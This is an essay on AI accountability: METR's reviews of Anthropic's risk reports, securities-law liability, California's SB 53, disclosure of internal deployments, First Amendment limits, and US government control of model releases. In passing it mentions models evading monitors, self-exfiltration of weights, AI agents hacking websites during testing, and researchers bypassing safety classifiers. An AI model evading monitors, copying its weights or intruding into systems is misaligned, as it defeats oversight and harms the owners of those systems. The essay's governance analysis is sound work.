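The best test so far of outside checking in AI came on 5 November 2026, when METR published two documents about Anthropic. In its August risk report, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A twofold speedup would have been an early warning under the company's safety framework. Anthropic acknowledged that it was less confident about this than before, SiliconANGLE reported at the time.

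METR had also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible" the factor had exceeded two overall. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

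METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration and might already have crossed the warning threshold. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, especially since METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The more serious problem is that Anthropic's public wording sounded firmer than its private analysis, and only someone who had read both could have known this.

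In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the supporting evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds.

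Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the redacted evidence is probably stronger than the published case and wants Congress to demand the full report. The redacted evidence may be stronger, but readers cannot check, and METR described much of it as open to several interpretations.

Investors never see the bank letters and stock counts behind an audit opinion, but they can place some trust in it because the auditor has followed published standards, an inspector may examine the working papers, and a court can order the auditor to pay damages for careless work. METR has no such standards to follow and no inspector, so readers have to trust its staff's skill and honesty.

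### Access and publication terms

For that assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it still relied on Anthropic's records.

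The terms have improved since the summer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review but did not, and it made no redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic then announced employee-like access for a METR team and gave up the veto, though it kept the power to require narrow redactions. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, tests of independence that would have been familiar to the SEC in the 1930s.

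OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a narrower pilot, in which four outside groups each work on an agreed topic. Transluce, for instance, will review only OpenAI's internal tests of its models' behaviour after training. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in.

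| Checker | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Company auditor | The accounts and the records behind them | A signed opinion that the company cannot edit |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Much of what an employee can see, for a team of six | Its own reports; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, tests and internal use, within an agreed scope, for a team of six over four months | Its own reports; OpenAI can redact confidential facts and ask for delays |
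| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests, for six weeks | As for Apollo Research |

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls it essential that OpenAI has agreed to let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because it lets readers tell whether an evaluator found nothing or was not allowed to look. Auditors have long been able to make this clear by qualifying their opinion, or refusing to give one, when a client withholds records.

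OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it makes less sense for a false statement in a safety report, since people may be relying on that statement in the meantime.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can end its access.

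Gyges is right about the access, and this is the most serious weakness. The SEC can suspend an offering that lacks an independent audit, but a developer faces nothing similar if it dismisses its evaluators. Still, Gyges goes too far in ruling out METR as a check altogether, since METR publicly contradicted Anthropic less than two weeks before the company sold $81 billion of shares. Five days later Anthropic said it had met its threshold. The company had already warned investors that this might be imminent, so METR may have influenced only the timing, or nothing.

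Someone other than the managers could also choose the evaluator, as a committee of directors chooses a company's auditor. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, is an obvious candidate. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

### Section 11

A false statement in a prospectus can be very expensive, mainly because of section 11 of the Securities Act. If a registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or left out a material fact it should have included, people who bought the shares can sue. They usually do not have to prove that they read the document or that anyone meant to deceive them.

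If the statement was false, the company has almost no defence, even if the mistake was honest. Its directors, the officers who signed the document and the underwriters are also liable, as is the auditor for the accounts it certified. They can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what the document said, which is called the due-diligence defence. For the audited accounts, directors and underwriters need only show that they had no good reason to doubt the auditor.

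This gives the underwriters and auditor a strong reason to check the company's claims before the sale. Lawyers call such outsiders gatekeepers because a company can hardly sell shares to the public without their help and they risk their own money and reputation by giving it.

To use the defence, underwriters and accountants have to check what the company tells them. In 1968 a federal judge ruled on a misleading registration statement by BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys. The underwriters had accepted the company's answers without reading its main contracts. The accounting firm's reviewer had also asked questions but, in the judge's words, "did nothing to verify" the answers. The court held the underwriters and accountants liable along with the directors.

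The damages formula is simple in outline. For each share, the buyer can claim the price she paid, up to the offering price, minus what the share was worth when she sued or what she got for selling it earlier. Suppose a company sells 400 million shares at $25, raising $10 billion, and the price has fallen 40 percent to $15 by the time the buyers sue. The starting figure is

($25 − $15) × 400 million = $4 billion.

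The defendants can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall in the share price. If they show that the whole industry's shares dropped 25 percent over the same months, they might cut the damages from $4 billion to $1.5 billion. The burden of proof is on the defendants, not the buyers. An underwriter is normally liable for no more than the total price of the shares it underwrote.

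Most cases settle for far less than the starting figure, but settlements can still be large. Underwriters and other defendants paid about $6 billion to settle claims over the bonds and shares of WorldCom, a telephone company that had hidden billions in expenses. Some of its former directors paid with their own money.

No outside evaluator of AI faces anything similar. If METR made a careless mistake, it would lose some of its reputation but probably no money. Copying section 11 directly might drive such groups away, because a small nonprofit could not survive one large judgment. Lawmakers who wanted gatekeepers for AI would need firms that can pay damages, either themselves or through insurance.

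### What a false safety report costs

The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Kodama and Chen explain that a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, misleading people about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework. The maximum is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the revenue at which a developer counts as large. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, it is 0.002 percent. If releasing a model a few weeks early brought in $10 million a day, the developer would earn back the maximum fine in less than two and a half hours.

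Only the state attorney general can seek the fine. A hospital that relied on a false report cannot sue under SB 53, and neither can its patients. Employees can sue if the company punishes them for whistleblowing, but those suits do not compensate anyone harmed by the model. The law also excuses a false statement if it was reasonable at the time and the developer made it in good faith. Section 11 gives directors and underwriters a roughly similar defence, but not the company itself.

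New York raises the limit to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

Victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims, though they would have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused their injuries. If the developer has sold shares to the public, investors can also sue over false statements in its prospectus. If shares in an offering the size of Anthropic's fell 40 percent, the starting figure for damages would be about $32.5 billion. A false sentence that could bring a $1 million fine in a transparency report could therefore expose the developer to thousands of times that amount in a prospectus.

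### Enforcement so far

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks. According to Fortune, the company replied that the extra safeguards applied only if a model could also act by itself for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

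The attorney general does not appear to have announced a fine against OpenAI or anyone else by early December. A year is a short time, since courts took 35 years to apply section 11 as thoroughly as the BarChris judge did. But the dispute exposes a weakness in the law, because a developer writes the promises the state will hold it to and can then argue about what they meant.

The federal government has used an older power, its authority to investigate possible violations of consumer protection law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had administered the Securities Act in its first year, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in such an inquiry. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and said that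 people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena does not mean that a company has broken the law.

The FTC can act against deceptive practices, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. This authority covers any product, so the agency doesn't need to show that a model passed a computing threshold or that a disaster would kill more than 50 people. If a company advertised its model as safe for hospitals while hiding tests that showed it was unsafe there, the FTC could bring a case without a new AI law.

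The FTC's power has two large gaps, however. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, and must instead obtain an order and then show that the company broke it. It also protects only consumers whom a claim might mislead, and patients at a hacked hospital may never have heard the claim. An FTC inquiry could still reveal important facts, because the agency can compel companies to hand over documents and METR cannot.

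### Would heavier liability make the reports vaguer?

AI developers might respond to heavier penalties by saying less, or by surrounding each fact with warnings. Bankers similarly predicted that section 11 of the Securities Act would frighten honest companies out of the market. Congress softened the section in 1934, partly by letting defendants subtract from damages any losses that had other causes. Prospectuses did become long and defensive, and companies usually leave financial forecasts out of them because a wrong forecast can lead to a lawsuit.

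But a vague prospectus can still expose a company to liability. Section 11 also makes companies liable for leaving out required facts, so Dry Creek could not protect itself by describing its promoters' 40 percent stake as "significant". Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg studied the wording of IPO prospectuses in 2012 and found that companies that disclosed more were less likely to be sued. Disclosure may not explain all of the difference, since more honest companies may also disclose more, but if vagueness were the best protection, we would expect the opposite result.

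Anthropic's prospectus provides similar evidence. The company's statements about the acceleration of its research became more specific as it prepared to sell shares subject to liability under section 11.

The objection is much stronger for promises and predictions, and SB 53 already gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A better rule would treat facts and judgments differently. Developers could reasonably bear strict liability for factual claims, such as "The model refused 4,900 of 5,000 attempts", while a good-faith defence makes more sense for opinions, such as "We believe the remaining risk is low".

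Securities law already has a workable rule for opinions. In a 2015 case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed that opinion. Under such a rule, a developer that wrote "we believe the model is safe" could be liable if it did not disclose that it had not run the obvious tests, or that its own experts had warned against release.

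Heavier liability could still discourage testing, because a developer that never checks whether its model can hack into hospital computer systems has no bad result to publish. The Securities Act addresses this problem by listing what a company must find out and report, including audited accounts. An AI law would need a similar list of required tests, and someone would have to update it as models become too capable for the existing tests.

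## What would a document published at release leave out?

A document published at release would leave out most of what happens inside the company beforehand, everything that changes afterwards, and facts that attackers or rivals could use. In the United States, courts might also rule that a developer can't be required to include its own judgment of how dangerous its model is, because the Constitution limits what a state can make a company say.

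### Before anyone outside has the model

Dry Creek's shares cannot cost the public anything until somebody sells them, so it made sense for the Securities Act to focus on the sale. An AI model can do damage as soon as it exists. Thieves can copy the weights, an employee can misuse the model, or the model can break into other people's computers while working for its developer. OpenAI was using the agent that entered the Australian Medicare site internally. Techdirt's *9th circuit* page also mentions OpenAI tools that hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during testing in the summer of 2026.

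SB 53's transparency report comes too late for such events. Developers must publish the report when they deploy a model, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is evaluation by that party. A company could therefore run thousands of copies of its best model internally for a year without publishing the report. A pause in releases, like Anthropic's in November 2026, can postpone the report while the company keeps using the model internally.

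*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions to fill this gap. The list covers any model a developer uses for privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's core systems. Models the public can also use are included, which is sensible because a model inside the company may have access that no customer could give it. The questions fall into four groups.

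| Group | Example | Reason to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What share of the computing used to run models goes to internal ones? | A rising share may mean the company is automating its research |
| Use | What share of changes to the training system does a human expert review? | A faulty model could corrupt its successors |
| Safeguards | Has anyone tested whether the model can consistently fool its monitors? | Monitoring is little use if the model can evade it |
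| Governance | Roughly how many employees can use the model, and how senior are they? | An insider could misuse it |

The question about human review is one of four that Charnock and colleagues would prioritize. Even an answer that sounds good could be alarming. Suppose AI agents make 120,000 changes to a training system in a year, one in 2,000 is harmful, and experts review 95 percent of them. Even if the experts catch every harmful change they review, about three of the 60 harmful changes will get through.

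Charnock and colleagues want a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The public would get a summary, while regulators or outside evaluators would get the details. Their proposed list of what to report draws on earlier research and on what developers already publish. Nobody has yet shown that outsiders could use this information to prevent harm.

They admit that outsiders would struggle to check a report, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a false statement would stay on the record. That seems too optimistic when the maximum fine in California is $1 million. They also acknowledge that a company may investigate itself less thoroughly if it has to publish what it finds. Rivals could even respond to news that one developer had moved much of its computing power to internal research by doing the same. These are good reasons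 to let an outside evaluator investigate confidentially. Charnock and colleagues mention a 2026 assessment of this kind, in which METR examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### What the laws require on internal use

Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency office summaries of its assessments of these risks, either quarterly or on another "reasonable schedule" it chooses. The law does not list what the assessments must contain. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules on frameworks and quarterly summaries.

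The EU's Code of Practice is more specific. A company's report to the European AI Office must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Kodama and Chen explain that companies must also set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The Code treats a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company as an insider threat. Charnock and colleagues still find the European and Californian rules too vague about what a developer must reveal.

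### After release

The 1934 Act made listed companies keep reporting after they had sold their shares. AI developers have at least as much to report after releasing a model, because they can change it every week by retraining it or connecting it to a web browser. Other businesses also build it into their own products.

SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but each developer describes in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. Suppose the developer of the hospital-hacking model sets the bar at a rise of five percentage points in the break-in success rate over the previous version. Eight updates that each add four points would take the rate from 40 to 72 percent without a new report. If the developer instead had to compare each version with the last one it reported on, the second update would trigger a report.

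New tools are harder to fit into such a rule because the weights can stay the same. A text-only model that can explain how to break into a hospital's network may be able to do it once it has access to a command line. Charnock and colleagues describe a suggestion by Delaney and others that would cover both kinds of change. The developer would update its report whenever something invalidated its published safety case. In the bioweapon example, one claim was that customers could not retrain the model. If the developer started selling retraining as a service, that claim would be false and a new report would be due. If nothing invalidated the safety case during a quarter, a short note confirming it would be enough. The rule only works if there is a safety case, and SB 53 does not require one.

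A continuing report would also need evidence from actual use. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) covers risk assessments made after release, and near misses as well as harm. For the hospital-hacking model, the developer might report how many accounts it has closed over attempted break-ins, how many attempts got past the safeguards, and what tools the model has gained since the last report.

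A company that builds the model into scheduling software may notice a failure before the developer does. The EU Code therefore requires developers to tell such companies, and users, how to report incidents. After a serious incident, the developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the problem, then send a final report within 60 days. If the developer has posted the weights for download, it has no records of what people do with their copies, so a continuing report could include little about use.

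### Who decides what to black out

The wording that gets past the hospital-hacking model's refusals would let an outside expert check the developer's claims about its safeguards, but it would also let a criminal bypass those safeguards.

SB 53 allows a developer to redact its public documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York also permits redactions, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

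Under the Securities Act, a company that wanted to keep part of a contract secret needed the agency's agreement. A developer in California decides for itself what to leave out of the published document, and California's statute does not require it to send the full version to anyone. The attorney general could presumably demand the missing passages in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect them.

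A developer may also have promised to keep a supplier's information confidential. Andrea Martinez points out that if a rule covers only the developer's own trade secrets, the developer can't be sure how much of the supplier's information it may remove.

### Public, tiered and confidential reports

A developer can disclose information to some parties without publishing it. Kolt and colleagues, who did the work at Google DeepMind, proposed tiers of disclosure. Only government would see commercially sensitive details, such as how a developer trains its models and what training runs it has planned. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts, and to other developers if those developers shared theirs. Kolt and colleagues concede that the two kinds of information overlap, because a technique for making a model behave well can also be a commercial advance.

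For the hospital-hacking model, the tiers might look like this.

| Fact | Reason for secrecy | Who could use it in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 98 percent of attempts at misuse | None | No need for confidence |
| The wording that gets past a refusal | Criminals would copy it | Government testers, other developers |
| An unfixed flaw the model found in hospital software | Criminals could exploit it | The software's maker |
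| The size of the developer's next training run | Rivals could adjust their plans | Regulators |

Confidential sharing has already led to security fixes. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. The testers found several ways to bypass the classifiers, including some that worked on almost any request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Publishing those methods immediately would have made misuse easier.

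People outside the confidential tier cannot act on information they never see. If the public gets only the first row of the table, a hospital cannot tell whether the 98 percent figure includes the latest tricks, and voters cannot press their representatives about a danger they have not heard of. A disclosure law that keeps much of the information secret becomes a law on reporting to government, so its value depends on what officials can do with the reports.

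California's rules on internal use largely fit this pattern. Only staff of the emergency office with a specific need to know may read the quarterly summaries. The statute expressly allows the office to forward reports of critical safety incidents to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but gives no such permission for the summaries. The office's annual report covers only incidents. If a summary described a serious danger, the office would have no power under SB 53 to stop the company from using the model, and no clear way to alert anyone who had that power.

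### When the state makes a company speak

The First Amendment protects companies from censorship and from some laws that force them to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three tests that courts use, and the choice of test can decide the case.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. Under the *Central Hudson* test, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

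The easiest test for the state to meet comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court allowed Ohio to require that information. Under this test, a state can generally make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

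Courts have since become less willing to use the *Zauderer* test. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that made certain pregnancy centres, most of them opposed to abortion, post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Court reasoned that the notice was about the state's services rather than the centres' own, and that abortion was a controversial topic.

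The SEC lost a similar dispute over the conflict minerals rule. Companies that could not rule out a link to armed groups in Congo had to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A federal appeals court struck down that requirement in 2014 and again, after a rehearing, in 2015. In the first opinion, Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that it made a company "confess blood on its hands". The court left most of the rule in place, including the duty to investigate where the minerals came from.

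In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a law that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech, misinformation and other contested categories. The court suggested that a state could still require a company to publish its existing policies. A law requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks is fairly close to such a requirement, although SB 53 also requires the frameworks to cover specific topics.

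Confidential reporting might not avoid the problem. The same court blocked a California law that required online businesses to assess the risks their services posed to children, even though those assessments went to the attorney general on request and were not made public.

Ordinary securities disclosure has largely escaped such challenges. In 1978 the Supreme Court listed the exchange of information about securities among the kinds of communication that government can regulate without violating the First Amendment. A prospectus mostly contains facts about the seller, for someone deciding whether to buy. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that a court applied *Zauderer* to an SEC rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares, although it rejected the rule on other grounds. The conflict minerals statement was also in an SEC filing, so whether a disclosure rule survives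 a First Amendment challenge seems to depend more on what a company has to say than on which agency requires it.

### How a required safety case might fare

The closest guide is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a Ninth Circuit decision of 9 November 2026 on two California climate laws. The court allowed the state to require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges treated these figures as commercial speech because they were factual and bore on "capital transactions".

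The court found two other requirements probably unconstitutional. One made companies report emissions by suppliers, customers and others outside their control. The other made them publish an assessment of the financial risks they faced from climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges objected that such an assessment required predictions about an uncertain future and value judgments on a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and one of the three judges dissented in part.

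A safety case contains both facts and judgments. "Twelve of 100 volunteers completed the tasks" is a fact about the developer's own product, much like an emissions figure. "Few criminals would keep trying, so the remaining risk is acceptable" is a prediction about other people followed by a value judgment. A court that followed *Sanchez* might not let the state compel a developer to publish that second statement.

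California could reply that a safety case concerns a product the company has chosen to sell, whereas the climate assessments covered the whole future of a business. It could cite *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the same court treated required economic information about particular drugs on the market as commercial speech. That argument works best for facts a buyer would want. But the people most exposed to a catastrophe are not buyers, so the disclosures that matter most to them are the hardest to defend as commercial speech. A better argument would be that a disaster could also bankrupt the developer, which would make the risk relevant to its investors.

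Evidence could matter as much as the wording. In *Sanchez*, the judges gave weight to the state's studies showing that mandatory reporting of companies' own emissions reduced them by about 7 to 8 percent. The state had no comparable evidence for indirect emissions. Defenders of an AI safety law would have trouble producing such studies, because they could not count the catastrophes the law prevented.

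The judges also said that California could have regulated emissions directly instead of making companies write about climate risk. By the same reasoning, a court might more readily accept a ban on releasing a dangerous AI model than a duty to explain why the model is safe, which would be an odd result. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that requiring official approval before release would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, partly because the amendment probably does not protect a model's weights. Their conclusion is far from certain, since they also favor approval as policy and the law on software as speech remains unsettled.

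The safest course for a legislature would be to require developers to publish their test results, methods and known failures, and to let readers judge whether the model is safe. The document would include most of what an expert needs, but it would omit the part of a safety case in which the developer must commit to its own judgment that the model is safe.

### The xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, whether any of it is under copyright, and whether it contains personal information. xAI challenged the law in court, arguing that it forced the company to speak and took its trade secrets.

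On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He reasoned that the summaries help people choose between models and are therefore probably commercial speech, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, which is easier for the government to meet, and thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning. The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

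xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* announced a brief on California's side of the speech question, which is notable because the institute exists to defend free speech. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

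A win for California would not settle whether SB 53 would survive a challenge, because listing data sources involves much less judgment than assessing catastrophic risk. If a court did strike down part of SB 53, the rest could survive because the statute makes its provisions severable. A federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would override the California, New York and Illinois laws and set national transparency rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, warns that the override does not depend on those rules remaining in force. If a court struck down the federal rules on First Amendment grounds, the state laws could remain blocked with nothing in their place.

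## What has government control of AI releases looked like?

The US government has controlled AI releases mostly through private negotiation. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and got OpenAI to limit the release of a third. It has since written rules for reviewing new models but has not published them. China has a more regular system. Officials there must accept a chatbot before the public can use it, but they test it mainly for forbidden content.

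### The case for asking permission first

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and 23 colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave three reasons to treat the most capable models differently from other software. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after releasing it. Models also spread when thieves copy the weights or the developer posts them. The group wanted safety standards and compulsory reporting. Because a fine punishes a company only after it has broken a rule, they suggested that governments might also require a licence to deploy the riskiest models, as they do for running an airline or a bank.

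This argument depends on the harm being irreversible. A developer can compensate a customer for a chatbot's bad tax advice, but a fine cannot undo an epidemic, and a developer without enough assets could not pay for the damage anyway.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea into a procedure in which a developer would need approval before a very large training run and again before deployment. To win the second approval, the developer would have to show by experiment that the model was safe. Salvador based the procedure on drug and aircraft regulation, but listed serious difficulties, including how to define "safe enough" and how to avoid wasting time on harmless models.

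Reviewing a model before release also delays its benefits. For example, the model with fifty million subscribers produced $15 billion a year in benefits against $10 billion in expected harm when the risk was 1 percent. A 30-day review would delay about $1.2 billion of benefits ($15 billion × 30/365), so it would be worthwhile if it cut the first year's expected harm by more than about 12 percent. A review that found a fixable flaw might easily do that, unless criminals already had an equally capable model.

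Recent bills in Congress have favoured compulsory testing over licences. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) mentions two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and the draft Great American AI Act includes security testing.

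### What an approving agency would need

An agency would need a standard before it could refuse a release. For the hospital-hacking model, it might set a maximum for how often a skilled attacker using the model, with its safeguards on, could break into a replica of a hospital's network. It would also have to decide what to test. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended choosing developers for review instead of individual models, because a system's abilities now depend on the software and computing power around the model as well as the model itself.

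The standard could be public even if the tests were secret. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules long specified the encryption key length that triggered a review, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

The number of staff an agency needs depends on how long each review takes. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson's observation that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, an agency would have about six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30.

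The agency would also need a deadline, and a rule for what happens if it hasn't acted by then. De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. James Landis chose much the same default for the Securities Act. Supporters of approval should worry that an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through by doing nothing. Drug regulation has the opposite default, but if silence means refusal, officials can block a product indefinitely without giving a reason.

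### From Mythos to an executive order

In the United States, events began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. By early May, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). That month the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

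President Donald Trump was due to sign an order on AI releases on 21 May. A leaked draft had allowed for 90 days of access to models before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that the White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had called him that morning, reportedly to pass on fears that voluntary review would become licensing.

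Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days. The order also states that its section on model releases must not be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

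Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom it chooses together with the government, though many news reports described them as a wait before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves. A developer could follow the procedure exactly and still have no date for public release.

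### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States, and even if the person worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

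The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find security flaws. Reporters who obtained Lutnick's letter to Anthropic differ on what it said. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions and threatened civil and criminal penalties. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), relaying Reuters, reported that he cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Both accounts could be accurate, since Lutnick could have cited a rule about foreign military intelligence without explaining why these two models fell under it.

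In a letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power to help test them.

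### OpenAI's limited preview

The government next approached OpenAI, this time before a release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. The next day, OpenAI launched a limited preview "at their request", and wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

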